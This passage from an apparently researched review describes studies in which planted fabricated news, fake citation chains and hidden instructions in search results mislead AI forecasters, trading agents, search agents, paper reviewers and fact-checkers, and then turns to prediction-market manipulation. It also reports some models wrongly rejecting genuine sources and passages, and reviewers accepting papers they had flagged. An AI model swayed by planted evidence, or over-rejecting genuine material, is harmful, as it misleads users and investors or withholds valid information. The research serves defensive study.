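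The politics results are the most worrying for election forecasting. Both rebuilt systems found nearly every planted article there and reversed at least twice as many forecasts as the single search. On questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, by contrast, a single search found the article in only 5 per cent of runs, because the archive held many genuine price reports that ranked above it. These reports protected the forecaster only by making the planted article harder to find, because models that did read it reversed 88 per cent of the opposing forecasts on those questions.

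### Whether more articles have more effect

The two teams seem to disagree about whether more fabricated articles have a larger effect. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, the share of low forecasts that crossed 0.5 rose from 56 per cent with one article to 70 with three, 74 with five and 89 with ten. When Zhang and Stadie added paraphrased copies to their archive, the hybrid forecaster found at least one of them in 21 per cent of runs with one article and 28 per cent with eight, while the reversal rate went from 28 to 29 per cent.

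The most likely explanation is that the extra articles affected the forecasts in different ways in the two experiments. Lu and Zhang's search returned 84 per cent of the planted articles, and the model that rated results for relevance gave them an average of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine news. The forecaster seldom had trouble finding a planted article, so each extra one took up more of what the model read. When five articles were planted, they filled about four of the ten places for documents that the basic forecaster could keep. When planted articles made up at least three quarters of the documents kept, the average probability moved by 0.39.

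Zhang and Stadie's hybrid forecaster usually missed the article, and a search tends to find either all paraphrases of a story or none of them. When four articles presented the same invented event from different angles, the forecaster found at least one in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 25 per cent when the four shared an angle. The reversal rate was 42 per cent with the varied articles and 25 per cent with the similar ones, though with only 44 questions this gap could be due to chance. Lu and Zhang had varied the angle of their articles from the start, so the two studies' results are closer when the comparison uses Zhang and Stadie's varied articles.

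Models may also differ in how many false articles it takes to move them. Zhang and Stadie took confident stock forecasts and showed the model either one or three false articles pointing the other way. One article reversed 76 per cent of the forecasts, and so did three. A single report apparently had the full effect on their larger models, while the small models in the other study kept moving as reports accumulated. Finding only one suspicious article in the evidence is therefore little reassurance for someone defending a forecaster built on a recent model.

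Lu and Zhang also found that stricter document selection can make a forecaster more vulnerable to false articles. One of their forecasters kept only the five most relevant documents and was told to rely on base rates and distrust single-source reports. It was more accurate than the basic version without planted articles, but five false articles moved its forecasts slightly further (0.22 against 0.18, after subtracting the effect of balanced articles). The stricter selection removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the false ones, so on average 3.7 of its five documents were planted.

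### Two false articles that contradict each other

A fabricator may want to make a forecast useless rather than move it in a particular direction. Zhang and Stadie expected that two false articles with opposite implications would make the model cautious, with a forecast close to zero and too small for a user to act on. They tested this on 41 stock questions, using simple forecasters that read both articles.

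Without any false articles, 68 per cent of the forecasts were that small. One false article reduced the share to 30 per cent, and adding the contradictory article left it at 31 per cent. The typical forecast was nearly twice its original size. But the fabricator lost control of the forecast's direction, which agreed with the first article in 86 per cent of cases when that article appeared alone and in 44 per cent when the contradictory article was added.

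In one case, a model predicted that Texas Instruments shares would rise 0.6 per cent over five days. It then read two fabricated articles, one about a supply contract with Apple and the other about a government lawsuit over price-fixing. With the contract listed first, it predicted a rise of 4 per cent, and with the lawsuit first, a fall of 6.5 per cent. The order rarely mattered that much. On average, being listed first raised an article's win rate by about nine percentage points, and the content of the articles mattered more.

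The models' written explanations mentioned the conflict in 83 per cent of cases, but none of the 614 explanations hedged about the direction. The AIA Forecaster did a little better because its agents split between the two sides, so their forecasts partly cancelled out when averaged. Even so, 61 per cent of its forecasts were cautious with the two false articles, compared with 76 per cent with none.

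The answer format may have made caution harder. The forecasters had to give a single expected return and could not refuse, so a model that predicted either a large rise or a large fall had no good way to report that. A forecast near zero would have described neither. Zhang and Stadie ran this test only on stock questions, and it is unclear whether a model would move towards 0.5 when giving a probability. A company that relies on such forecasts could ask for a range as well as a single number, which would at least let the model show that both outcomes are possible.

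### Why average accuracy can hide the damage

On Zhang and Stadie's stock questions, reading a false article did not make the forecasts less accurate. The simple forecasters predicted the direction of the price correctly 48 per cent of the time without the article and 52 per cent of the time after reading it, a difference that chance could explain. A company that checked only accuracy might therefore not notice that false articles were misleading its forecaster.

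The average hides two large, opposite changes. The team chose each article's direction before anyone knew the outcome, and 96 of the 183 articles pointed the right way. On those questions, accuracy rose from 46 to 86 per cent. On the 87 questions where the article pointed the wrong way, it fell from 50 to 15 per cent. The forecaster mostly followed the article in both groups, so its overall accuracy ended up close to the share of articles that pointed the right way, about half.

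The result was similar on the ForecastBench stock questions. Accuracy fell from 51 to 27 per cent when the article was wrong and rose from 59 to 88 per cent when it was right, while average accuracy barely changed. In both tests the researchers made sure the model read the article, so the effects would be smaller if the model had to find the article itself.

Average accuracy hides the damage only when the fabricated articles are right about as often as the forecaster. That is easy to achieve with short-term share prices, whose direction is close to a coin toss. If the articles had pointed the wrong way three times in four, the same figures imply an accuracy of about 33 per cent, and a company that tracked its forecasts' accuracy would soon notice.

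On Lu and Zhang's questions, the effect of fabricated articles on accuracy depended heavily on which answer they supported. Only 15 per cent of the events happened, so an article supporting "yes" was usually wrong. Five such articles raised the Brier score of their best forecaster from 0.184 to 0.432 (lower is better). Five entirely invented articles supporting "no" improved it slightly, to 0.177. A fabricator who pushes forecasts towards the usual outcome can therefore control a forecaster's answers while making it look more accurate.

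This matters most to someone who bets on the forecasts. If AI systems buy into a pump-and-dump scheme, their owners lose money when the price falls back, but their record over many such trades may look like ordinary bad luck. Checking which article each forecast relied on might reveal what happened, but comparing average accuracy before and after the attack would not.

### What frozen archives leave out

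All these results come from private archives of past news. Neither team published false articles on the web, since that could have misled real readers and investors. Zhang and Stadie's archives contained a few thousand passages, a tiny fraction of what a commercial search engine covers, so a planted article would face more competition on the live web. Lu and Zhang's archive was much larger, and their search still found 84 per cent of the planted articles among 17.4 million others, which is some evidence that the effect doesn't depend on size.

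Commercial search engines may also rank an unknown website low or take days to index it. The rebuilt systems lacked the companies' own search tools, including Grok's search of posts on X, so the commercial products could find planted articles at rates higher or lower than 88 and 90 per cent.

A frozen archive also leaves out any denial that a fake story would prompt. Disney would quickly dispute a report of a $2.5 billion fine, and an AI forecaster that searched a few hours later might find the denial. But a fake story can do harm before anyone denies it. Zhang and Stadie cite a fake press release from September 2021 that announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose by about 30 per cent before Walmart denied the story.

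### AI trading agents that read false news

Some AI systems go beyond forecasting and decide whether to buy or sell. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave false information to a simple agent that traded 15 US stocks and counted how often it changed its decision. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, and read the news it was given without searching for more. False information changed 62 per cent of its decisions on average. A specific invented event changed 79 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for a vague claim about investors' mood. In 150 runs without false information, no decision changed.

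Text that tried to give the agent new instructions worked only 14 per cent of the time. The agent mostly ignored commands that conflicted with its task, but acting on news was part of that task. A company that tests its trading agent only against hidden instructions would miss the larger weakness, which is fabricated news.

Newer models were also vulnerable. Wang and Saxena mixed unlabelled false items into the news, and these changed between 46 and 72 per cent of decisions across four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The test used the 12 items that had worked best on the first agent, so a typical false story would probably have less effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but it never changed its decision when the false items appeared in a separate block marked as adversarial, so an artificial test can easily make a model look safe. In another test, which used a marked block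 and five of the strongest items, GPT-5 changed 45 per cent of its decisions.

These rates depend heavily on what the agent already planned to do. When it owned no shares, false news changed 58 per cent of its decisions in one test on five stocks. When it already owned the shares, the rate was zero because it was going to sell them anyway. Wang and Saxena also surrounded the false item with up to 240 other headlines, which made no difference, but those headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the false claim.

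Agents that search for news themselves seem to change their decisions less often. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made small misleading changes to genuine Bitcoin news and added the altered articles to an agent's archive every day for 60 days. Altered articles made up 69 per cent of what the agent retrieved, but its decision differed from the original on only 27 per cent of days (16 out of 60). False news written by another method made up more of what the agent retrieved (73 per cent) but changed fewer decisions (15 per cent). Liu and colleagues' figures may overstate the effect of false news alone, because their method also altered the agent's instructions to make it more prone to biases such as overconfidence.

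Altered news can change an agent's decisions without losing it money. Liu and colleagues' agent earned 23.5 per cent over the two months with genuine news and 22.3 per cent with the altered news. Under one of the weaker attacks it earned 52.7 per cent, presumably by luck. Returns on a single asset over such a short period are a very poor measure of how badly an agent was misled.

The fake-news test in *TradeTrap* (2025) has the same weakness, although its result looks more dramatic. An agent that chose freely among about 100 large technology-heavy US stocks earned 7.8 per cent in a simulated October without news, 11.6 per cent with genuine news and 5.3 per cent with false news. If that pattern held over many months, it would mean that false news leaves an agent worse off than no news. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8 per cent with false news and took much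 smaller risks. *TradeTrap* presents this as close to its normal result, but the same agent earned only about 1 per cent in the clean runs of other tests, so it is hard to tell what effect the false news had.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, ran a much larger set of simulations. In each one, they altered headlines about one company on one day in ways that human readers could not see, then followed a ten-stock portfolio to the end of a 14-month period. They did this for every company and every day with suitable news. With unaltered headlines, the portfolio earned 19.2 per cent. One method of alteration reduced that by an average of 3.7 percentage points and the other by 3.2. The largest reduction was 17.7 points, and in at least one simulation the portfolio earned 4.6 points more.

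One of the methods behind these losses stopped the model from recognising the company's name, and the other added negative text that only the model could read, so neither tested whether a model would believe an invented story. The size of the losses also suggests that the simulated portfolio was very sensitive to small changes, since one altered decision affected the money available for every later trade. Rizvani and colleagues point out that the portfolio usually stayed profitable, which would give its owner little reason to look for a problem.

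## Why do AI forecasters and evaluators accept evidence they cannot check?

A model that reverses its forecast after reading a false article may be unable to detect that the article is false, or it may detect a problem and use the article anyway. Zhang and Stadie tested for both and found cases of each.

### Telling fabricated news from real news

The researchers took 195 sets of five passages from their forecasting experiment. Each set had one fabricated article among genuine news. They showed four models each passage on its own, along with the forecast date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated. The models flagged 98 per cent of the fabricated articles, but also 46 per cent of the genuine passages.

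| Model | Fabricated articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% | 1.5 |
| All four | 98% | 46% | 2.1 |

A flag is therefore weak evidence that a passage is fabricated. If one passage in 20 is fabricated, a flagged passage has only about a 10 per cent chance of being fake. A forecaster that discarded every passage it flagged would lose nearly half its real news.

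The models did much better when told that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, and picked the right one in 94 per cent of cases. To do that, a model has to rate the fabricated passage as more suspicious than the other four, so the models can evidently rank passages by how suspicious they look. But they can't set the right threshold for calling a passage fake, because that depends on how many fakes there are, and a forecaster reading live news isn't told the number.

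Even the 94 per cent may be weak evidence of an ability to recognise falsehood. The fabricated articles all reported dramatic events, so they probably stood out from routine coverage for that reason alone, as a genuine scoop would.

### Doubts that never reach the forecast

Zhang and Stadie had another model read the written explanation for each forecast made with a false article present. The simple forecaster cited the invented event as the reason for 95 per cent of its answers, the AIA Forecaster's agents for 77 per cent of theirs, and the Grok system in 80 per cent of its runs. The forecasters questioned whether the event was real in only 4 to 6 per cent of the explanations. A model's explanation does not reliably show how it reached its forecast, but these explanations are consistent with the large shifts in the forecasts.

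The AIA Forecaster's supervisor flagged weak sourcing more often. In 29 per cent of the runs with a false article, it noted that the event rested on a single wire report or was missing from other coverage, but it had no rule for acting on this. Its forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, so doubt about the main evidence tends to leave that average in place, even though most of the agents relied on the false article. In 300 runs where every part of the system received the article, the supervisor replaced the average ten times.

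### The publisher's name

Human readers often judge a story by who published it. Lu and Zhang tested whether their AI forecasters did the same by attributing identical false articles to major wire services, to obscure websites or to the outlets most common in their archive. The average probability moved by nearly the same amount in each case (0.215, 0.212 and 0.214, respectively).

A forecaster following Bayes' rule would react more strongly to a story from a wire service, if she were sure the name was genuine, because a fabricator has more trouble getting a story published there. Lu and Zhang conclude that their models' reasoning does not take the publisher into account. But their system condenses articles into bullet points before it forecasts, which may sometimes have removed the publisher's name. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more influenced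 by a famous name.

### Proposed causes

Zhang and Stadie mainly blame missing knowledge, because a model can't tell a real event that happened after its training from an invented one. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study that is consistent with this explanation. On an established test of web research, leading models mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had, and their performance dropped sharply when they had to go beyond what they knew.

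A model has to rely on what it reads when it lacks knowledge of a topic, but that doesn't explain why it fails to compare one article with another. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They wrote 587 questions that GPT-5 could not reliably answer without reading those articles, then placed one false article at the top of the first search results.

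A false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent, although other articles supported the truth and the model could search almost without limit. With the false article, it used its search and reading tools 6.61 times per question, hardly more than the 6.45 times without it, and its stated confidence stayed high. Accuracy among a small group of people using the same search tool fell from 98 to 93 per cent.

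The task may discourage checking. A forecasting prompt contains instructions to weigh evidence and give a number, but none to find out whether the evidence is true. Shah and Ozgur suggest, but did not test, that training may also have taught models to read the top search result and answer, which works well when nobody has tampered with the search. A general instruction to be careful seems too weak to fix this, since Lu and Zhang told their stricter forecaster to discount speculative coverage and its forecasts still moved slightly further than the basic one's.

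Models also seem to mistake relevance for reliability. A fabricator writes an article to fit the question, so Lu and Zhang's relevance filter rated the false articles well above genuine news. Genuine articles had too much influence as well. The average forecast was 0.20 when the search found nothing and 0.46 when it found three to five articles. Some of that rise may be justified, because likely events can attract more coverage, but only 15 per cent of all the events happened. In the cases Lu and Zhang describe in detail, the forecaster called the planted stories "recent confirmed developments" and explicitly gave the base rate less weight.

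### Politicians' statements taken at face value

A forecaster can also go wrong with evidence whose origin is certain. On 6 October 2025, President Trump ordered his envoy to stop all diplomatic contact with Venezuela. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gave Claude Opus 4.6 research material from that month only and asked whether either government would confirm direct contact with the other by the end of the year. According to FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word*, the model gave a probability of 10 per cent.

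Trump telephoned Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, on 21 November, and both men later confirmed the call. The squared error was 0.81. Claude mentioned Trump's history of abrupt reversals in its explanation but still treated his announcement as a reliable guide to what he would do.

One bad forecast is weak evidence, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance still happen one time in ten, and FutureSearch picked this case because it went wrong. Better evidence comes from expert reviewers who examined the model's mistakes on a larger set of questions. They found that one of its main failures of strategic reasoning was overlooking that a stated position can be a negotiating tactic. When forecasting a threatened strike at Nigerian universities, for example, the model relied on a union leader's warning that there would be "no going back" and gave little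 weight to his remark at the same press conference that the union would meet later to decide when to begin.

Leaders make dramatic announcements both when they mean them and when they are bargaining, so even an accurately reported announcement is only modest evidence that they will act. A model that assumes leaders will do whatever they say will make the same mistake when the quotation is invented.

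### Why search agents looked harder to fool

Every model in the forecasting studies was easy to mislead, but Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between models in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* Their test, SearchGEO, used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answered every question once with ordinary search results and six times with results manipulated in different ways to promote a particular product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the planted recommendation. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8 per cent of the manipulated cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4 per cent, and the average for all 13 models was 13.4 per cent.

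These rates are lower than the forecasting results partly because they are averages across six manipulations. Three of the six used hidden text or a misleading summary in the search listing and almost never worked. The other three gave the model false evidence to read. When three apparently independent sources backed the product, Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in 73 per cent of cases, about the same as the reversal rate for Zhang and Stadie's market questions.

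The task was also easier to get right. False results replaced at most three of the ten results in a search, so the models usually had genuine alternatives to recommend. The models had also learned a good deal about health and consumer products in training. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question, so it seems to have relied heavily on that knowledge. A model forecasting next week's share price has much less knowledge from training to rely on.

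An answer also either recommends a product or doesn't, whereas a probability can shift by any amount. In the manipulation where false sources cited one another, 15 per cent of the answers that did not recommend the product still moved substantially towards it.

A model's resistance on one task may not carry over to another. Claude and GPT models had the lowest rates in Chen and colleagues' test, but in Zhang and Stadie's stock experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 reversed 75 per cent of opposing forecasts and GPT-5.6 reversed 87 per cent.

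Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score may also reflect a general tendency to reject unfamiliar things. Chen and colleagues also asked models to recommend "skills", add-ons that extend what an AI agent can do. Claude accepted none of 18 invented skills, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17. But when the search results were genuine, Claude wrongly rejected the real agent platform OpenClaw or its skills in eight of ten cases, and GPT-5.4-mini never did. Claude made no such errors in small tests with other tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. Still, Claude Sonnet 5, the successor to Sonnet 4.6, showed a similar pattern with news, flagging every fabricated article and 68 per cent of the genuine passages.

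### Sources that only look independent

Chen and colleagues also varied how many false sources they showed Gemini 3 Flash. When the sources seemed independent, the model endorsed the product in 39 per cent of cases with one source, 55 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three. Showing it several copies of one source made little difference. The model therefore discounted plain repetition but counted different-looking sources as separate evidence, much as people did in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments on correlation neglect.

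Moving the false results up or down the list had no significant effect either. That counts against Shah and Ozgur's suggestion that models rely on whatever comes first. They could not test this suggestion because their false article was always at the top.

Invented references were the most effective manipulation on average. An official-looking source with made-up credentials succeeded in 14 per cent of cases across the 13 models. The rate rose to 37 per cent when a review cited that source and a forum post cited both, even though the citations showed that all three depended on one origin. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar error in AI systems that check medical claims. They gave too much credit to additional evidence from the same clinical trial, even when they recognised the shared source.

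### AI reviewers and invented papers

An AI reviewer can read a whole scientific paper but usually can't inspect the experiment behind it. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about AI experiments that never took place. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and the team averaged their scores. To set the acceptance threshold, the team ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32 per cent.

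Among the invented papers, those that claimed extraordinary improvements did best, with 67 per cent passing the threshold and 82 per cent passing a slightly lower one. Those that relied on selective comparisons did worst, at 32 and 49 per cent, but even they did about as well as real submissions.

Some reviewers raised a concern about a paper but still recommended it. o3 questioned the integrity of 38 per cent of the papers with exaggerated results, then gave a third of the papers it had questioned a score high enough for acceptance. GPT-4.1 questioned only 2 per cent. As with the AIA Forecaster's supervisor, no rule linked the concern to the final number.

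Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for fabrication while reviewing 50 real and 50 invented papers. The share of papers flagged by at least one reviewer rose from 57 to 86 per cent, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent. Some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved, since half the papers were real.

The models did little better when detection was their only task. o3 flagged 98 per cent of the invented papers but also 84 per cent of the real ones, and o4-mini flagged real papers more often than invented ones. The team did not test human reviewers, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better. The text of a well-written fake contains few clues, and human reviewers often don't see the raw data either.

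### Fact-checkers and judges

Models also follow false evidence about subjects they could have learned in training, so missing knowledge can't fully explain why they accept it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested models on common health questions, using web documents that experts had labelled helpful or harmful and others that an AI had written to mislead. The misleading documents made the answers much less accurate, but accuracy fell less when the models also had helpful evidence.

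*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026) reports results for six models. When the models were given helpful documents, nearly all their answers agreed with the medical evidence. Agreement could fall almost to zero when they were given misleading documents written from scratch, which did more harm than harmful pages from the real web. Adding a single helpful document to a misleading set substantially improved the answers. The models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than other false health claims, perhaps because developers had trained them to be careful on that subject.

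Amirshahi also tested five models as fact-checkers, on scientific claims about COVID-19 and on rumours reported in the news. The models often reversed their verdict when the evidence took the opposite side, and they struggled to give stable answers when two documents disagreed. Good evidence should change a fact-checker's verdict, but these models tended to repeat a document's position without assessing whether the document was credible.

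AI fact-checkers can fail even when nobody has altered the evidence. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) reworded claims to make them harder to search for and reason about, without changing their factual meaning. The accuracy of AI fact-checkers with web search fell from 78.7 to 53.7 per cent. Ou and colleagues left the evidence alone because they consider tampering with evidence on the open web often unrealistic. That assumption is doubtful, given how much the Pravda network publishes and how easily anyone can buy space on a press-release wire.

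False evidence in training data can also make an automated fact-checker less accurate. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, trained a small model on a collection in which 3.1 to 7.4 per cent of the sentences were false additions, then tested it with clean evidence. In the worst case, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by 47 per cent, from 0.28 to 0.15. That model scored poorly even without the false sentences, and the largest relative drop on an easier data set was 15 per cent.

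AI judges, models that grade other models' work, can also be misled. *GEO-Bench* (2026) used one to look for text edited to rank higher in AI search. The judge could detect every effective method, but it missed many individual edits when the researchers fixed the rate of false alarms.

Models are also bad at recognizing their own mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' test, models that had recommended a planted consumer technology product rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while an outside model rated the same answers at 0.30. When the manipulation had failed, the two ratings were close, at 0.80 and 0.75. A model's review of its own answer may therefore be most misleading when false evidence has changed that answer.

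### Newer and larger models

In Chen and colleagues' test, larger models were generally harder to fool than smaller ones from the same company. The table gives the share of manipulated cases in which each model endorsed the planted recommendation.

| Company | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.0% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini: 0.8% | GPT-5.4-nano: 6.4% |
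| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 9.1% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 20.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 21.2% | Gemini 3 Flash: 31.4% |

Size is a weaker guide to resistance when comparing models from different companies. GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a buyer can't judge a model's resistance from its size or price alone.

Newer models have improved unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash endorsed fewer planted recommendations than Gemini 3 Flash overall (25.8 against 31.4 per cent), but more when the false sources cited one another (75 against 66 per cent). In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, accuracy with the false article present rose with each newer model, from 3.8 per cent for GPT-4o to 8.4 for o1, 16.7 for o3 and 18.2 for GPT-5. Much of that gain came from better general performance. o3 kept 35 per cent of the accuracy it had without the false article,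 while GPT-5 kept only 28 per cent.

Models that reason at length before answering seem to have some advantage. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested search agents on 300 cases with unreliable search results and found that reasoning models and systems built for extended research were generally more resistant. GPT-4.1-mini in a simple search system did worst, with the manipulation succeeding 90.5 per cent of the time. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the order of conflicting documents generally affected reasoning models less. But a model unaffected by order can still choose the wrong document every time.

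Extended research is less clearly an advantage in forecasting, where the systems that searched most also found the most planted articles. Recent models also resisted those articles poorly, and the four that Zhang and Stadie tested on market questions were about equally easy to mislead. The study did not test the companies' most capable models, which may do better. But even a larger model cannot have learned in training about an event that happened afterward, so it could only improve by looking for independent confirmation and lowering its confidence when it finds none.

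## Do prediction markets filter false evidence or pass it on?

A trader who believes a fake poll can lose money, so she has a reason to seek confirmation, which AI forecasters rarely do. Suppose a contract on candidate A trades at 50 cents and a fake poll lifts it to 60. A trader who recognises the fake can pay 40 cents for the opposite contract, which pays a dollar if A loses. If A's real chance of winning is still 50 per cent, she earns an average of 10 cents per contract. Her purchases also push A's price back down.

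The same incentive works against someone who moves the price simply by buying. In both cases, correcting the price depends on other traders noticing the error, having money ready on the exchange and expecting to earn enough to justify the effort.

### Why a manipulator might make prices more accurate

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators can even make prices more accurate. They start from a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which some traders know something about an asset's value and others, called noise traders, trade for unrelated reasons. Informed traders profit at the noise traders' expense. Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price near some target and will accept losses to move it there.

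The other traders don't know the manipulator's target, but they correct for the average push they expect, so the average target doesn't affect the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading adds noise, which informed traders can profit from. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, doubling the noise doubles the informed trader's expected profit but leaves the price just as accurate, because she increases her trading in proportion. Accuracy improves only if traders respond to the larger profit by collecting better information.

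Hanson restates the argument in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that a manipulator can raise the price at that moment by buying, if other traders think the purchase might reflect real knowledge. His claim is about the average over everything a manipulator might want, and he says the theory's assumptions do not cover every case.

One of those assumptions is that the manipulator affects the price only by trading, so informed traders can still find out the truth. Someone who fabricates a poll corrupts the information itself, so the traders who are supposed to correct the price may move it the wrong way.

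### Laboratory markets

In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market where some traders earned a bonus for a higher price. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) write in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that the manipulation failed because the other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price and allowed for it. In a second experiment, *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who watched the prices and forecast the asset's value without trading. The manipulators earned more when observers forecast a particular value. They tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

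Deck, Lin and Porter then gave the manipulator much stronger incentives. Eight ordinary traders each received a clue about whether a share would pay 100 or nothing, and the clues were correct two times in three. The manipulator knew the answer, held a third of the money in the market and earned money only when the forecasters watching the market backed the wrong outcome.

In two versions without manipulators, the average price had correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 with the best estimate possible from all eight clues. With manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Experienced forecasters did no better than guessing, and beginners did worse, with a correlation of −0.51 between their forecasts and the truth.

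The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70 per cent of the periods in which they were active, although profit was not their aim. That weakens the argument that losses will deter manipulators. But Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour manipulators, and they ran only one session of each version.

Even in the manipulated market, the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell still helped to predict the answer, and the forecasters who earned most relied on it. The manipulators took part in 57 per cent of trades but placed only 22 per cent of the offers. An AI forecaster that reads only the latest price would miss this information, though a manipulator who expected others to use it could place misleading offers too.

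### The Romney trader

A trader on Intrade, then a large prediction market, used standing offers to hold a price in place during the 2012 US presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined every transaction in the market and found that a single anonymous account had lost almost $7 million betting on Mitt Romney. In the final two weeks, that account supplied about a third of all the money bet on him.

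On election day the account offered to buy huge numbers of Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents on the dollar and to sell Obama contracts at about 70 cents. Nobody could push Obama's price much above that without first buying all the Obama contracts the account was offering. Prices on Betfair, a larger exchange, moved towards Obama as news arrived, while Intrade's barely changed for hours. The trader spent more than $375,000 in the 90 minutes from 7.30 pm and then withdrew. Obama's price on Intrade quickly jumped to Betfair's level.

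Other traders had a strong incentive to buy Obama contracts at 70 cents, and many did. But buying every Obama contract on offer at 7.30 pm would have cost more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. For several months Obama's price had also been 5 to 10 percentage points lower on Intrade than on Betfair. Exploiting that gap required a deposit on each exchange and exposed traders to currency movements.

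The trader's motive is unknown. Rothschild and Sethi think the trader was more likely trying to lift donations, morale and turnout than running a financial scheme, but they can't rule out that the trader sincerely believed Romney would win. A sincere bettor could have bought Romney contracts more cheaply on Betfair, though that was difficult for Americans. In another version of their paper, they call the manipulation modestly successful but find that the market's forecasts were still highly accurate.

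### How long a false price lasts

Past cases can't show exactly how much a manipulator changed a price, because nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided this problem by choosing markets at random. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where traders used play money they could convert into charitable donations. In some markets they bought enough contracts to raise the price by 5 percentage points, in others they lowered it by 5, and they left the rest alone.

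| Time after the trades | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | about 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

The trades contained no information, yet more than half of their effect on the price remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that other traders learn from the price, so some of them mistake a random price change for a sign that someone has information.

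After a week, markets with many traders had reversed 33 per cent of the push, compared with 17 per cent for those with few. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus had reversed 47 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the others. The Metaculus gap could be due to chance, but an outside estimate should help traders recognise a wrong price.

The markets were very small, with 27 traders on average. The experiment excluded any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than about $2. A follow-up pushed each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72, in 110 markets that used a currency traders could exchange for dollars. The effect faded somewhat faster but was still visible six days later.

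At the opposite extreme, Kalshi claims that a million-dollar bet on Spencer Pratt moved the odds for only nine seconds, which is plausible for such a prominent market. The economist Colin Camerer found in 1998 that the effect of large bets at racetracks, where bettors tend to agree on the odds, vanished within about 20 minutes, though he had cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes.

### Why small markets correct slowly

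Most large prediction markets use an order book, a list of people's offers to buy and sell at stated prices. When there are few offers, a small purchase can use them up and move the price a long way. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Hanson's solution, an automated market maker that always offers to trade. Whoever runs the market covers the market maker's losses, up to a known maximum.

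A number called b determines how much money it takes to move the price. Under Hanson's rule, raising the price of a yes-or-no contract from p to r costs b × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)], where ln is the natural logarithm. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 costs about 0.22b, which is about $22 if b is $100 and $2,230 if b is $10,000. The maximum subsidy is b × ln 2, or about $69 for the smaller b and $6,930 for the larger.

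The same rule also gives a trader's expected profit from correcting a false price. If the true probability is 0.5, someone who moves the price back from 0.6 expects to earn about 0.02b. That is $2 in the smaller market, hardly enough to justify spending an hour investigating a poll, and $204 in the larger one. Traders therefore have little reason to check polls about the obscure races that journalists also tend to overlook.

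### When a price becomes evidence

The price on a small market matters more because people other than its traders see it. Polymarket and similar platforms have announced partnerships with CNN, CNBC, Dow Jones and Yahoo Finance, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (2026). The Intrade price also prompted many news stories in 2012. In HuffPost's *One Trader Apparently Lost Millions Boosting Romney On Intrade*, Rothschild and Sethi note that manipulating it cost less than a prime-time television commercial.

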